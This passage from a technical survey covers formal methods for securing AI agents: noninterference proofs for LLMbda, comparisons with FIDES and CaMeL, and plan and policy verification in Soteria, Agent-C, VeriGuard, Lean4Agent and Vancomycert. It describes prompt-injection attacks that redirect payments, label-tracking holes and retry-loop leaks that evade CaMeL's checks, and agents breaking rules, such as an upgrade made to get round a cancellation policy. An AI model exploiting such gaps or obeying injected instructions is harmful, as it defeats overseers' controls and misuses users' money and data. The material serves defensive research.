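The proof is easiest to follow for a model that always gives the same response $M(c)$ to the same conversation $c$. If two runs start out indistinguishable at $m$ and both finish, their results are also indistinguishable at $m$. This follows by rule induction over the big-step derivation of the first run.

The proof first needs a fact that Garby and colleagues call confinement. Any result computed under $pc$ has a label at least as restrictive as $pc$, and a step under $pc$ can change the conversation only if $pc$ may flow to the conversation's label both before and after the step.

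At a prompt, the induction hypothesis gives indistinguishable prompt values and conversations in the two runs. There are then two cases.

If the observer can see every label in the prompt and the conversation, there are no hidden parts in which the runs could differ. After the interpreter erases the labels, the two texts $c_0$ and $c_1$ are therefore equal, and

$$r_0=M(c_0)=M(c_1)=r_1.$$

Both runs parse the same response into the same code. The derivation for running that code is smaller than the one for the whole prompt, so the induction hypothesis applies to it.

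If some label is hidden from the observer, adding the prompt makes the conversation hidden in both runs. The two responses may then differ completely, and an attacker may have dictated one of them. But the code in each response runs with a hidden $pc$, so by confinement its result is hidden and the conversation stays hidden. The observer cannot distinguish two hidden values, whatever they contain.

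The first case uses only the fact that a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs, and the second uses no fact about the model. A rule can therefore include a model with billions of weights without anyone analysing it. The proof does require the same model to answer in both of the runs being compared. This is slightly stronger than the requirement in the proof of the spending cap, which allowed someone to retrain the policy halfway through a run.

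### Models that answer at random

When a model answers partly at random, the same prompt can produce different responses, but the probability of each response stays the same. Garby and colleagues therefore compare probability distributions over results as the observer sees them. Runs that get stuck or never finish have no result, so the probabilities can add up to less than one.

Garby and colleagues found that comparing only the runs that finish gives the wrong definition of influence. Suppose an agent uses a trusted conversation to choose between a $10 and a $20 payment, each with probability one half, and then reads an email. With the first email, every run finishes. With the second, half of the runs that chose $20 get stuck. Among finished runs, the chance of a $10 payment is one half with the first email and two thirds with the second, although the email affected only which runs finished.

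Their definition instead calls two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ compatible if some $\omega$ is at least as large as both:

$$\exists\,\omega.\quad \mu\le\omega,\quad \nu\le\omega,\quad \textstyle\sum_q\omega(q)\le 1.$$

In the example, $\mu=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $\nu=(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$, so $\omega=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ satisfies the definition. If the first email always led to a $10 payment and the second always to $20, the entries of $\omega$ would have to add up to 2, which the definition doesn't allow.

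When every run finishes, compatible distributions must be equal. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average probability of not finishing. In the example, the distance and the average probability are both 12.5%.

The main theorem is that indistinguishable starting points give compatible distributions for every program in the language, including programs that generate and run code. To construct $\omega$, the proof uses a second semantics with 76 rules, which replaces a computation with a dummy value as soon as its label becomes hidden. This semantics finishes at least as often as the real one, so its distribution $\omega$ is at least as large as the real distribution. Hidden data never affects $\omega$, so it is the same for any two indistinguishable starting points. When the observer can see a prompt, its text is the same in both runs, so each response has the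 same probability in both.

The proofs and the interpreter that calls the model are both written in Lean. Another theorem shows that the interpreter's results have the distribution that the rules define, provided each model response is an independent draw that depends only on the conversation so far. A model service that remembered earlier conversations would break this assumption, because an email read in a discarded copy could then affect a later answer in the trusted conversation.

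### A leak that needs three labels

LLMbda programs can also test labels with `l ? e`, which returns true if the value of `e` may flow to `l`. A tool could use this to decide how to treat its input. The test's result also needs a label, and an obvious choice is unsafe once there are three labels.

Suppose the labels are ordered Trusted $\sqsubseteq$ Supplier $\sqsubseteq$ Unknown, and $b$ is a yes-or-no value from a supplier's email, labelled Supplier. If $b$ is true, the program sets $x$ to a 0 labelled Unknown; otherwise it sets $x$ to an ordinary 0. The choice depends on $b$, so even the ordinary 0 ends up labelled Supplier. The program then tests whether $x$ may flow to Supplier. The answer is no exactly when $b$ is true, so it reveals $b$.

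If the answer gets only the current $pc$ label, Trusted, the supplier has turned a bit of the email into trusted data. This couldn't happen with only T and U, because $x$ would be labelled U in both cases. Garby and colleagues fix the problem by adding the label being tested against to the answer's label, so the answer here is labelled Supplier. Earlier, Austin and colleagues allowed label tests but proved noninterference only for two labels, while Bichhawat and colleagues allowed more labels but left out the tests.

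### FIDES and CaMeL

Two systems from 2025 had already applied information-flow control to agents. One is FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). It tracks labels as the agent runs and selectively hides information from the model. Its noninterference theorem covers any tools but only one form of agent loop, and treats the model as deterministic. To protect secrets, FIDES tracks the data that the agent copies, but not what someone could infer from which branch the agent took. The paper reports a "modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo compared with unprotected agents.

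In CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, the privileged model writes a Python program from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted data. A custom interpreter then tracks where each value came from and checks the rule set before every tool call (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025). If an injected instruction changes a recipient's address, the interpreter can refuse the call because the address came from an untrusted source. CaMeL can run many more kinds of plan than FIDES, but it has no theorem comparable to that of FIDES, and its designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

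Garby and colleagues found several holes in CaMeL's tracking. The simplest is that inserting an untrusted value into a string makes it trusted. Another uses a branch that the program does not take. Two variables, `tmp` and `rich`, start out true and public. If the account balance is above a threshold, the program sets `tmp` to false. Then, if `tmp` is still true, it sets `rich` to false. When the balance is high, the second assignment never runs, so CaMeL leaves `rich` public. The program can then email `rich` to anybody, even though its value reveals whether the balance is high. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974.

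To compare the systems, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda. They tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 16 user tasks, nine attacks on each, and three repetitions. They also reran CaMeL with its checks on and off. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not complete, so its totals are smaller.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
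|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 59.5% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 72.2% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 30.0% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 41.5% | 0 of 357 |

Turning on CaMeL's checks roughly halved the number of tasks it completed. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova found a similar drop on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where CaMeL completed 7 of 21 with its checks on. Their own system, TypeGuard, fell from 15 completed tasks to 8 when they turned on its checks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of utility as comparatively modest. The loss probably depends on how many tasks require the agent to act on what it has read, and banking has several such tasks.

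The table is weaker evidence for Randori's security. With GPT-5.2, attacks succeeded about as rarely against CaMeL with its checks off as against Randori. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needs a tool call that a plan written for the user's task would never contain, so writing the plan first is usually enough to defeat the attack. The claim that Randori matches the utility of unchecked CaMeL is also generous for MiMo-v2.5 under attack, since the two confidence intervals overlap by less than a percentage point. The theorem is the better reason to trust Randori's enforcement, because it rules out leaks like CaMeL's that a benchmark may never test.

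### When the payment has to depend on the email

An accounts agent that pays the amount written on an invoice is supposed to let the invoice influence the payment. Strict noninterference would forbid this, so the agent needs a way to make an exception.

LLMbda has an operation called `endorse`, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. When Garby and colleagues removed it from Randori, the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. But the protection no longer covers data once it is endorsed. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without `endorse`, the agent blocks that attack but can't do the legitimate task.

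Under these rules, an endorsed result is never more trusted than the current $pc$, so code generated from untrusted text cannot endorse anything as trusted. The rules also let endorsement change only trust, not secrecy. Garby and colleagues prove that secrets stay protected whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses.

A company can also restrict what the agent may endorse. Suppose it has 50 open purchase orders, each with a trusted amount and bank account, and the agent may endorse only the choice of order. An email can then influence which order the agent pays, by at most $\log_2 50\approx 5.6$ bits, but it can't introduce a new account. FIDES has a similar option for small sets of values. Restricting endorsement in this way doesn't help with AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the account number comes from the file. Garby and colleagues have not yet proved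 a formal bound for their version.

### Repeated runs and outside tools

Whether a program terminates can leak one bit of a secret, and an agent that retries after each failure can repeat the leak. CaMeL's retry loop is outside the interpreter that tracks labels, so a program could test a different bit on each attempt and learn it from whether the attempt was blocked. Twenty attempts would be enough to reveal a six-digit number.

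Randori avoids this by putting the loop inside LLMbda and debugging the agent's plan in a practice mode. The practice tools return artificial data, so the errors the model receives while revising the plan do not depend on a real email. The agent runs the plan on the real data only after the plan works in practice mode.

The theorem also assumes that all data sources are part of the program. Randori's bank is a simulated state that the program passes from one tool to the next with its labels intact. A real bank or database is outside the program and may return an attacker's text without the label it was stored with. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines a case in which an adversary plants an injection in a database, and the injection then passes from one agent to another. If the second agent treats the first agent's message as a trusted request, a proof about either agent alone will not cover the attack.

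The theorem also does not cover a real payment made in a run that later gets stuck, because LLMbda's big-step rules describe only runs that finish. The payment tool's check still applies to such a payment, but a theorem about real payments would have to compare the calls the agent makes during a run.

### Harm from trusted instructions

An agent can do harm even if it never reads an attacker's text. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent whose user books a private medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent suggests moving the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals what the appointment is for. A proof that untrusted text cannot influence the email would not prevent this leak, because the user wrote both the appointment and the instruction.

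Secrecy labels could block the email if something labels the appointment as private. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring tools to supply such labels. They checked a model of the agent in Alloy, a tool that searches all runs up to a chosen size. Alloy quickly found leaks when the model had no rules on data flow, and found none once the rules were added. Unlike a proof by induction, this search does not cover runs beyond that size.

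Strict labels would also block more than the private detail. Even "the meeting is now at 3 PM" depends on private data, since the appointment is why the meeting moved. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, or asking the user to confirm.

The model can also make a mistake. If it misreads a user's request to pay $1,500 as $15,000 in one run out of a hundred, whatever emails arrive, noninterference still holds exactly. The spending cap would limit the damage, but to stop the payment, the company would need to check the amount against the user's request.

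## Verifying the plan or program that the agent writes

A language model's weights are unreadable, but if the model writes a plan before it acts, the plan is a program with a known grammar. Software can then check everything the plan might do before the agent moves any money. A proof about the plan doesn't depend on any facts about the model that wrote it, just as the proof about the accounts agent's written policy didn't depend on any facts about the programmer.

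### Type soundness

The most familiar proofs of this kind concern type systems. A type system is a set of rules for deriving judgements such as $\vdash e:T$, which means that expression $e$ has type $T$. If `pay` takes a supplier and a number, the rules give a type to `pay(acme, 1200)` but not to `pay(acme, "soon")`. A type checker looks for a derivation before the program runs, and rejects the program if there is none.

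Type soundness is the theorem that a well-typed program never gets stuck, meaning that it never reaches a point where it has not finished and no rule of the operational semantics applies. Wright and Felleisen (1994), in *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness*, gave what became the standard method of proof. Textbooks now usually divide it into two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\textbf{Progress:}\quad & \vdash e:T\ \Longrightarrow\ e \text{ is a value, or } e\longrightarrow e' \text{ for some } e'\\
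\textbf{Preservation:}\quad & \vdash e:T\ \wedge\ e\longrightarrow e'\ \Longrightarrow\ \vdash e':T
\end{aligned}$$

A value is a finished result, such as 1200. Preservation makes "well typed" an inductive invariant, and its proof has a case for each rule of the semantics. By induction on the number of steps, every state the program reaches is well typed, so progress rules out a stuck state. Even with progress, a well-typed program can run forever.

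The theorem covers every well-typed program, whether a careful programmer, an attacker or a language model wrote it. Once the theorem is proved for the whole language, each new program needs only a quick type check.

The theorem's guarantee depends on what the types can express. An ordinary type checker would accept a program that pays Acme $1,200 a hundred times, even though the $120,000 total exceeds the company's $100,000 cap. To reject that program, the checker has to account for amounts.

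### Proof-carrying code

For richer properties, a checker may not be able to find a proof by itself. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) leaves that job to the program's untrusted author. The recipient publishes its safety rules, and the author sends a program together with a proof that the program obeys them. The recipient's software uses the program to work out which formula has to be true, and a small checker tests whether the proof establishes it. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still obeys the rules.

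The recipient has to trust only its own software. Finding a proof can be hard, as it was for the invariant $J$, but checking one is mechanical. Similarly, a language model wrote Tether's proofs and Lean checked them. An agent could in principle submit a proof with every plan.

### A faulty cancellation plan

*Soteria* describes a system in which the model writes only the plan, and an automated verifier looks for the proof. The verifier checks plans against tool contracts and against specifications, which are formulas about the whole sequence of tool calls. One specification for an airline agent is that before cancelling a reservation, the agent must check that the customer has not already flown any part of it:

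$$\forall c:\mathrm{Cancel}.\ \exists c':\mathrm{NoFlown}.\quad c'\prec c\ \wedge\ c'.\mathrm{id}=c.\mathrm{id}\ \wedge\ c'.\mathrm{result}=\mathrm{true}$$

In words, every cancellation $c$ has an earlier call $c'$ that checked the same reservation and returned "true". Specifications can also restrict where data comes from. For example, a specification can require the agent to take a refund amount from the reservation record, which stops the model from making one up.

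A plan is a guarded transition system. This is a graph whose nodes are stages of the work and whose edges each carry at most one action, such as a tool call. Each edge can have a guard, a condition that must be true before the plan may follow it. Here is one plan for the request "Cancel reservation RES123":

1. LOOKUP: fetch the reservation.
2. CHECK_AGE: calculate `hrs`, the number of hours since the customer booked.
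3. CHECK_RULES: if `hrs` is at most 24, go to DO_CANCEL. Otherwise, stop at NOT_PERMITTED.
4. DO_CANCEL: cancel the reservation and stop at DONE.

The plan looks sensible, but it never checks whether the customer has flown.

### The three checks

For each stage $s$, the verifier computes a formula $\Sigma(s)$ describing the values that the plan's variables can have when it gets there. An edge from $s$ to $s'$ with guard $g$ contributes

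$$\Sigma_{s\to s'}(s')=\delta\big(\Sigma(s)\wedge g\big),$$

where $\delta$ adds whatever the action on that edge establishes. For a tool call, this is the tool's postcondition. If several edges lead to the same stage, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". In the cancellation plan, $\Sigma$ at CHECK_RULES contains the postconditions of the first two tool calls, and at DO_CANCEL it also contains $\mathrm{hrs}\le 24$.

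This is essentially Floyd's method of attaching a proposition to each connection in a program, except that software works out the propositions. Soteria then passes three kinds of condition to Dafny, an automated program verifier:

- **Contracts.** Every call must satisfy the tool's precondition. For a call to tool $a$ with arguments $v$, this means $\Sigma(s)\wedge g\Rightarrow P_a(v)$.
- **Progress.** The plan must be able to reach every stage, so $\Sigma(s)$ cannot be contradictory. At a stage with guards $g_1,\ldots,g_n$, at least one must be true, so $\Sigma(s)\Rightarrow g_1\vee\cdots\vee g_n$.
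- **Specifications.** Every specification must be true at each stage where the plan can end.

For the third check, the verifier keeps proof-only logs of tool calls. Each entry records the step number, the arguments and the result, so the verifier can check whether one call came earlier than another by comparing their step numbers. When the faulty plan reaches DONE, the log of cancellations has one entry and the log of flown checks is empty. The specification requires a matching entry in the log of flown checks, so the proof fails. The system rejects the plan and returns the broken specification to the model so it can try again.

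The plan needs both a call to the flown check and a guard that prevents the cancellation unless the check returns "true". The specification requires both the call and that result.

Checking specifications only at the end can miss violations in runs that stop halfway if the specification requires a later action. For example, one specification for file-editing tasks requires the agent to read each file back after writing it. If the software crashes between the two calls, the run breaks this specification even though the plan passed. The flown check does not have this problem. A cancellation without an earlier check remains a violation whatever happens next, so if a plan could commit one, the verifier would find it at some final stage.

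### Why plans cannot contain loops

A company might want a plan that loops through a list of invoices and pays each one. Soteria rejects any plan with a cycle, because it computes the formulas in order from the first stage to the last, and in a loop the formulas at the start and end depend on each other.

Suppose each invoice is for at most $30,000. A verifier that adds this limit on each pass through the loop could work out that the total paid is at most $120,000 after four payments, which is over the cap even if the invoices on this particular list total only $80,000. To prove that the total stays within the cap, the verifier needs an inductive invariant, such as "the money already paid plus the amounts still on the list is at most $100,000, and no amount is negative". This is $J$ again, with the list in place of the approved payments.

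Someone has to find that invariant, and the model could do it. Dafny lets a program's author write an invariant next to a loop and rejects the program if the invariant is wrong, so the author doesn't have to be trusted. Soteria does not use this option. Its plan language has an action that repeats an operation for each item in a list, but the paper doesn't explain how the verifier handles it.

The proof also does not cover the agent's loop, in which the model writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation. The verifier starts each plan with empty logs. Under another airline specification, an agent that has looked up a reservation must not transfer the customer to a human until it has checked whether they have flown. A plan that only looks up a reservation satisfies this specification, and so does a plan that only transfers a customer, but running the first and then the second breaks it.

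This could also happen within a single turn. Soteria lets a plan call smaller, already verified plans, and it checks these sub-plans only through their contracts. Specifications of the form "every cancellation needs an earlier check" still hold when one plan follows another, because each cancellation still has its own check. A spending cap can fail because plans that each stay under it can together exceed it, just as two agents can each keep to their own limits and together exceed a shared budget.

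### How the agents performed

*Soteria* tested its method on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 tasks involving files, documents and terminals from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks. The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. With Soteria, none of them violated a specification on any task. The four baselines, an agent with no protection and three kinds of monitor, reached at most 93% conformance on any benchmark.

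A task counted as a success if the agent completed it without a violation. Soteria's success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best baseline's for the same model and benchmark. The largest gain was for Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks, from 46.5% to 90.4%. Without a plan, Opus often collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human. It made the expected database change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, compared with 100% with a plan.

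On Toolathlon, Opus completed 30.2% of tasks with no protection and 18.6% with Soteria. *Soteria* reports this as an improvement because more than half of the tasks the unprotected agent completed broke a specification, and excluding those lowers its success rate to 11.6%. But many of these specifications describe good working habits, such as listing a directory before writing a file, so someone who mainly wants the work done might reasonably prefer the unprotected agent.

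The main results also come from one attempt per task. The researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4 mini, allowing three retries for each plan instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, the best of the other methods tested, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On the customer-service tasks, Soteria cost roughly 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as the unprotected agent because the model had to write a new plan at every turn. It was cheaper on Toolathlon, where each task needed only one plan.

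### What the plan and the monitor each contribute

Soteria can use a plan in two ways. In strict mode, it runs only plans that have passed every check, and it allows only the calls that the plan permits next. If the tools behave as their contracts specify, the guarantee then comes from the plan. However, strict mode can also block harmless calls. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, but the plan covers only the cancellation, strict mode blocks the lookup.

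In the experiments, the plan was only a guide. The model could see the remaining steps but could propose any tool call, and a monitor checked each proposal against the specifications. The system also used plans that had failed some checks if the model ran out of retries. The guarantee therefore came from the monitor, as the results on the airline tasks confirm:

| Version of the agent | Conformance, GPT-5.4 mini | Success, GPT-5.4 mini | Conformance, Gemini 3 Flash | Success, Gemini 3 Flash |
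|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| Verification added | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| Sub-plans added | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| Monitor added | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Verification alone made little difference. With sub-plans available, 65 of GPT-5.4 mini's 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without them. Without the monitor, however, the agent still broke a specification in a fifth of its tasks. Most of those violations probably happened because the model departed from its plan, not because the plan was faulty.

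The table does not show how much verification helps once there is a monitor, because nobody tested the monitor with an unverified plan. AgentSpec, which monitors calls but has no plan, succeeded on 50% of the tasks with GPT-5.4 mini and 36% with Gemini. The full system succeeded on 60% and 62%, which suggests that having a plan helps the agent recover from a block. But AgentSpec also missed violations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a plan.

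Some specifications require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor cannot enforce this, but verification can show that every path through the plan includes the required action. When the plan is only a guide, though, the model may skip that step. Soteria's perfect score on such specifications is therefore a measured result, not the "hard conformance guarantee" the paper claims.

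### Restricting the model as it writes a call

Instead of verifying a whole plan, software can restrict each tool call while the model is writing it. This is how Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, enforces its specifications. For models whose token probabilities are available, it works as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, the software erases it and the model tries again.
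3. When the call is complete, the software asks Z3, an automated solver, whether the calls so far, followed by this one, could still be part of a sequence that satisfies the specifications.
4. If not, the software discards the call and the model writes another. After a fixed number of attempts, the software records an error message in place of a call.

The software therefore checks the specifications only on complete calls, before the tool runs, as any monitor does. Intervening earlier lets the software discard part of a call and keep the rest of the text.

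Kamath and colleagues prove, by structural induction on the derivation of the run, that every run that ends normally complies with the specifications. The induction needs a stronger property for the same reason that the payments agent needed $J$. One rule checks a call and a later rule adds it to the record, so the record's compliance before the second rule does not guarantee its compliance afterwards. They therefore add to the induction hypothesis that if a call is waiting, the record will still comply after the software adds it.

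Like the proof for every policy, this theorem holds for any model, but it does not cover runs that end in an error. For example, if a specification requires the agent to close every file it opens, and the model stops before closing one, the run ends in an error state. Z3 only shows that a compliant continuation is logically possible, and the real tools may never return the results that continuation requires.

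Besides reaching 100% conformance, Agent-C helped these models complete more tasks without a violation. On the ordinary retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's share rose from 76.5% to 80.5%, and GPT-5's rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. On the airline tasks, the gains were 1.5 and 4.8 points, respectively. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer has a forbidden goal. Sonnet carried out the harmful action in 29.4% of these runs without protection and in none with Agent-C. With Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, however, AgentSpec had a slightly higher completion rate than Agent-C (38.7% versus 35.8%).

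Providers of closed models do not reveal all the token probabilities, so with these models Agent-C can only reject a finished call and ask the model again. This version has the same guarantee but wastes more text. With Qwen3-8B, which can run both ways, restricting the call during generation instead of rejecting finished calls reduced input by 24% on retail tasks and 40% on airline tasks. It also raised the completion rate from 36.5% to 42.1% on retail tasks and from 36.7% to 39.3% on airline tasks.

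### Guard code written by a model

A model can also write the monitor's code. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) does this and formally verifies the generated code. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriGuard as using a solver to verify rules about individual actions.

The proof here is about the guard. Let $G(\sigma,a)$ be the generated code's decision on action $a$ in state $\sigma$, and let $C(\sigma,a)$ be the condition that the company wants to enforce. The verifier has to show that

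$$\forall \sigma,a.\quad G(\sigma,a)=\text{allow}\ \Longrightarrow\ C(\sigma,a).$$

If every action that satisfies $C$ also preserves an invariant, the proof that covers every policy applies, and the company can use the same guard in all later runs, whereas a planner needs a new check for each plan. The verifier could also catch coding mistakes such as the comparison that lets NaN through. However, a guard that refuses every action would also pass, as it would for any safety property.

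### Workflows modelled in Lean

Wang and colleagues verify workflows, which are outlines of the steps an agent should take. A language model carries out each step, which may involve several tool calls. Every step has a precondition and a postcondition, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish the precondition of each later step.

In one workflow for repairing software, the final step was supposed to verify the repair using evidence from an earlier step. But each step started with a fresh context, so the model would not have had that evidence. The check found this problem before anyone ran the workflow.

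The proof assumes that whenever a step's precondition is true, the model can produce a result that satisfies the postcondition. This makes it unsuitable for proving a spending cap. If a step's postcondition were "the total paid is at most $100,000", the proof would assume what the company wants proved. It also assumes only that the model *can* produce such a result, not that it always will. Lean proves only that the instructions fit together. A separate part of the system checks individual runs for failed steps, sometimes with another language model as the judge.

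To see whether the check predicts performance, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write a pool of workflows. For each of two benchmarks, they chose three that passed the check and three that failed, and ran them with five models. On 50 difficult software problems, the passing workflows solved 58.3% on average and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%.

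These differences are useful, but three workflows per group is a small sample. The passing software workflows also tended to have better retry loops and more precise descriptions of their variables. Repairing only the faults that Lean found might therefore bring a smaller improvement.

### When a model drafts the specifications

In Soteria, a language model drafts both the specifications and the plans. If a specification leaves out a condition, a plan that ignores that condition can pass verification. One could therefore object that the guarantee still depends on the model.

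The researchers rely on people to validate the drafts. They inspected each formula, then went through the written rules clause by clause to make sure that every enforceable rule about changing data had at least one specification. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks, which had 24, 33 and 41 specifications. The same specifications apply to every task in a domain, so checking them takes much less work than reading every plan. The checks didn't catch everything, and the researchers corrected some specifications and added others while auditing the results.

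The published list still appears to have gaps. The airline compensates passengers $100 each for a cancelled flight and $50 each for a delayed one. One specification requires the amount to be either $100 or $50 per passenger, and another requires the flight to have been cancelled or delayed. No specification links the amount to which of these happened, so an agent that pays $100 per passenger for a delay conforms. A clause-by-clause check can miss this kind of error because every clause has a specification.

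In another case, an unprotected agent upgraded a reservation to business class because the airline lets customers cancel business-class reservations. *Soteria* calls this a workaround that the airline does not permit. But an agent could do the same without breaking any of the 24 specifications if it looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and made the flown check before cancelling.

Another experiment seems more encouraging about model-written specifications. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail rules into a specification, and Qwen3-8B then got the same conformance and completion rates as with the hand-written version. But they reported this only for the ordinary tasks, and a missing condition would matter most when a customer is trying to exploit it.

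Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 conditions that a model had written for 12 workflows and found 36 errors, or about 2.5%. Correcting them did not change which workflows passed. But all 36 errors made a condition too weak. People are likely to find such errors harder to notice than overly strict conditions, because a weak condition lets more plans pass instead of rejecting good ones.

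## Proving properties of the learned policy itself

The starred line of the payments proof requires the policy to propose only positive amounts. Software can prove facts of this kind about neural networks much smaller than a language model. To find which fact to prove, we can treat the policy as an unknown function and look for a property that would make the induction valid.

Write $\pi(\sigma)$ for the action that the policy chooses in state $\sigma$, and $G(\sigma,a)$ for a condition on actions, such as a guard. If the starting state has property $I$, two lemmas are enough to show that every reachable state has it:

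$$\begin{aligned}
\textbf{System:}\quad & I(\sigma)\wedge G(\sigma,a)\wedge \sigma\xrightarrow{\,a\,}\sigma'\ \Longrightarrow\ I(\sigma')\\
\textbf{Policy:}\quad & I(\sigma)\ \Longrightarrow\ G(\sigma,\pi(\sigma))
\end{aligned}$$

In the proof that covers every policy, software checked $G$ before each action. The policy lemma shows that this check would always succeed, so the software can omit it. A proof assistant can handle the system lemma, which does not mention the network, and a network verifier can handle the policy lemma, which concerns only one decision at a time.

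### A theorem about an arbitrary dosing function

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, and too little may not cure the infection. The aim was to prove that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a limit $C_{\text{safe}}$, however long the treatment lasts.

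Their model treats the body as a single volume $V$, which absorbs the drug at rate $k_a$ and eliminates it at rate $k_e$. After $t$ hours, a dose $D$ contributes

$$C(D,t)=\frac{D\,k_a}{V(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t}-e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

to the concentration. This rises to a peak at $t^*=\ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a-k_e)$ and then falls. The contributions of several doses add up. The patient gets doses at a fixed interval, which must be at least $t^*$.

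Let $f$ be any function that takes the current concentration and returns a dose that is not negative. The property that makes the induction work is

$$\psi(f):\quad \forall c\in[0,C_{\text{safe}}].\quad c+C(f(c),t^*)\le C_{\text{safe}}.$$

In words, the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose must stay within the limit. As a made-up example, let $k_a=1$ and $k_e=0.1$ per hour, $V=50$ litres and the limit be 20 mg per litre. A dose then peaks after about 2.6 hours, and every 100 mg adds at most 1.55 mg per litre. If the current concentration is 12 mg per litre, $\psi$ allows a dose of up to about 517 mg.

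The theorem is that if $\psi(f)$ is true, the total concentration never exceeds $C_{\text{safe}}$, after any number of doses. The proof is by induction on that number:

1. One dose. The peak is the dose's largest contribution, so $\psi$ gives $c+C(f(c),t)\le C_{\text{safe}}$ at every time $t$. Since $c$ is not negative, the dose's own contribution is within the limit.
2. One more dose, before the patient takes it. The new dose contributes nothing yet, so the induction hypothesis applies.
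3. One more dose, after the patient takes it. Let $c'$ be the concentration at that moment, which is within the limit by the induction hypothesis. Every earlier dose has passed its peak, so together they contribute at most $c'$ from then on. The new dose is $f(c')$, and $\psi$ keeps $c'$ plus its contribution within the limit.

The third step shows why the interval must be at least $t^*$. A dose that has not yet peaked will raise the total later, like an invoice that the agent has approved but not yet paid. The payments proof counted such invoices with $\mathrm{sum}(P)$. The dosing proof instead requires the agent to wait until no earlier dose can still raise the total.

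Sirman and colleagues checked the induction in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq.

### Checking the dosing network

The network takes as inputs the patient's concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 neurons, and about 9,000 weights. The researchers wrote $\psi$ in Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of networks. Vehicle passes the property to a verifier called Marabou, which checks it for all values of the five inputs within stated ranges. Vehicle also exports the property to Rocq as an assumption.

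Marabou accepts only linear conditions. For a patient with known constants, $\psi$ is linear, because the dose's peak is a fixed number times the dose. But that number involves two exponentials, which are generally irrational, so the researchers replace each with a nearby number that is slightly too high or too low. The safe direction depends on which rate is larger:

- If $k_e<k_a$, the factor $k_a/(V(k_a-k_e))$ is positive. The difference $e^{-k_e t^*}-e^{-k_a t^*}$ is also positive, because the slower rate leaves more behind. To avoid underestimating the peak, one must round $e^{-k_e t^*}$ up and $e^{-k_a t^*}$ down.
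- If $k_a<k_e$, the factor and the difference are both negative. Their product is largest when the difference is furthest below zero, so one must round $e^{-k_e t^*}$ down and $e^{-k_a t^*}$ up.

The main text of *Vancomycert* prints these signs the wrong way round, but the code in its appendix has them right. One could also avoid the two cases. At the peak the concentration is momentarily constant, so $k_a e^{-k_a t^*}=k_e e^{-k_e t^*}$. Substituting this into the formula gives

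$$C(D,t^*)=\frac{D}{V}\,e^{-k_e t^*},$$

which has only one exponential, and rounding it up is always safe.

When the concentration is exactly at the limit, $\psi$ allows only a dose of zero, but this network's output is always slightly positive. Within 1% of the limit, the specification therefore requires a dose smaller than some tiny $\varepsilon$ and counts it as zero. The guarantee holds only if the equipment that gives the drug also treats such a dose as zero.

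### What the dosing proof leaves out

The formal total adds up the doses since treatment began and omits any drug already in the blood. With the figures above, suppose a patient starts at 15 mg per litre and gets a first dose that adds 5 at its peak. Twelve hours later, the formal total is about 2.2, but the true concentration is about 6.7. A function that acts on the formal total can then choose a dose that takes the true concentration to about 23, although the theorem's total never exceeds 20. Adding a term $c\,e^{-k_e t}$ for the drug present at the start fixes this. The term only decreases, so the same induction works.

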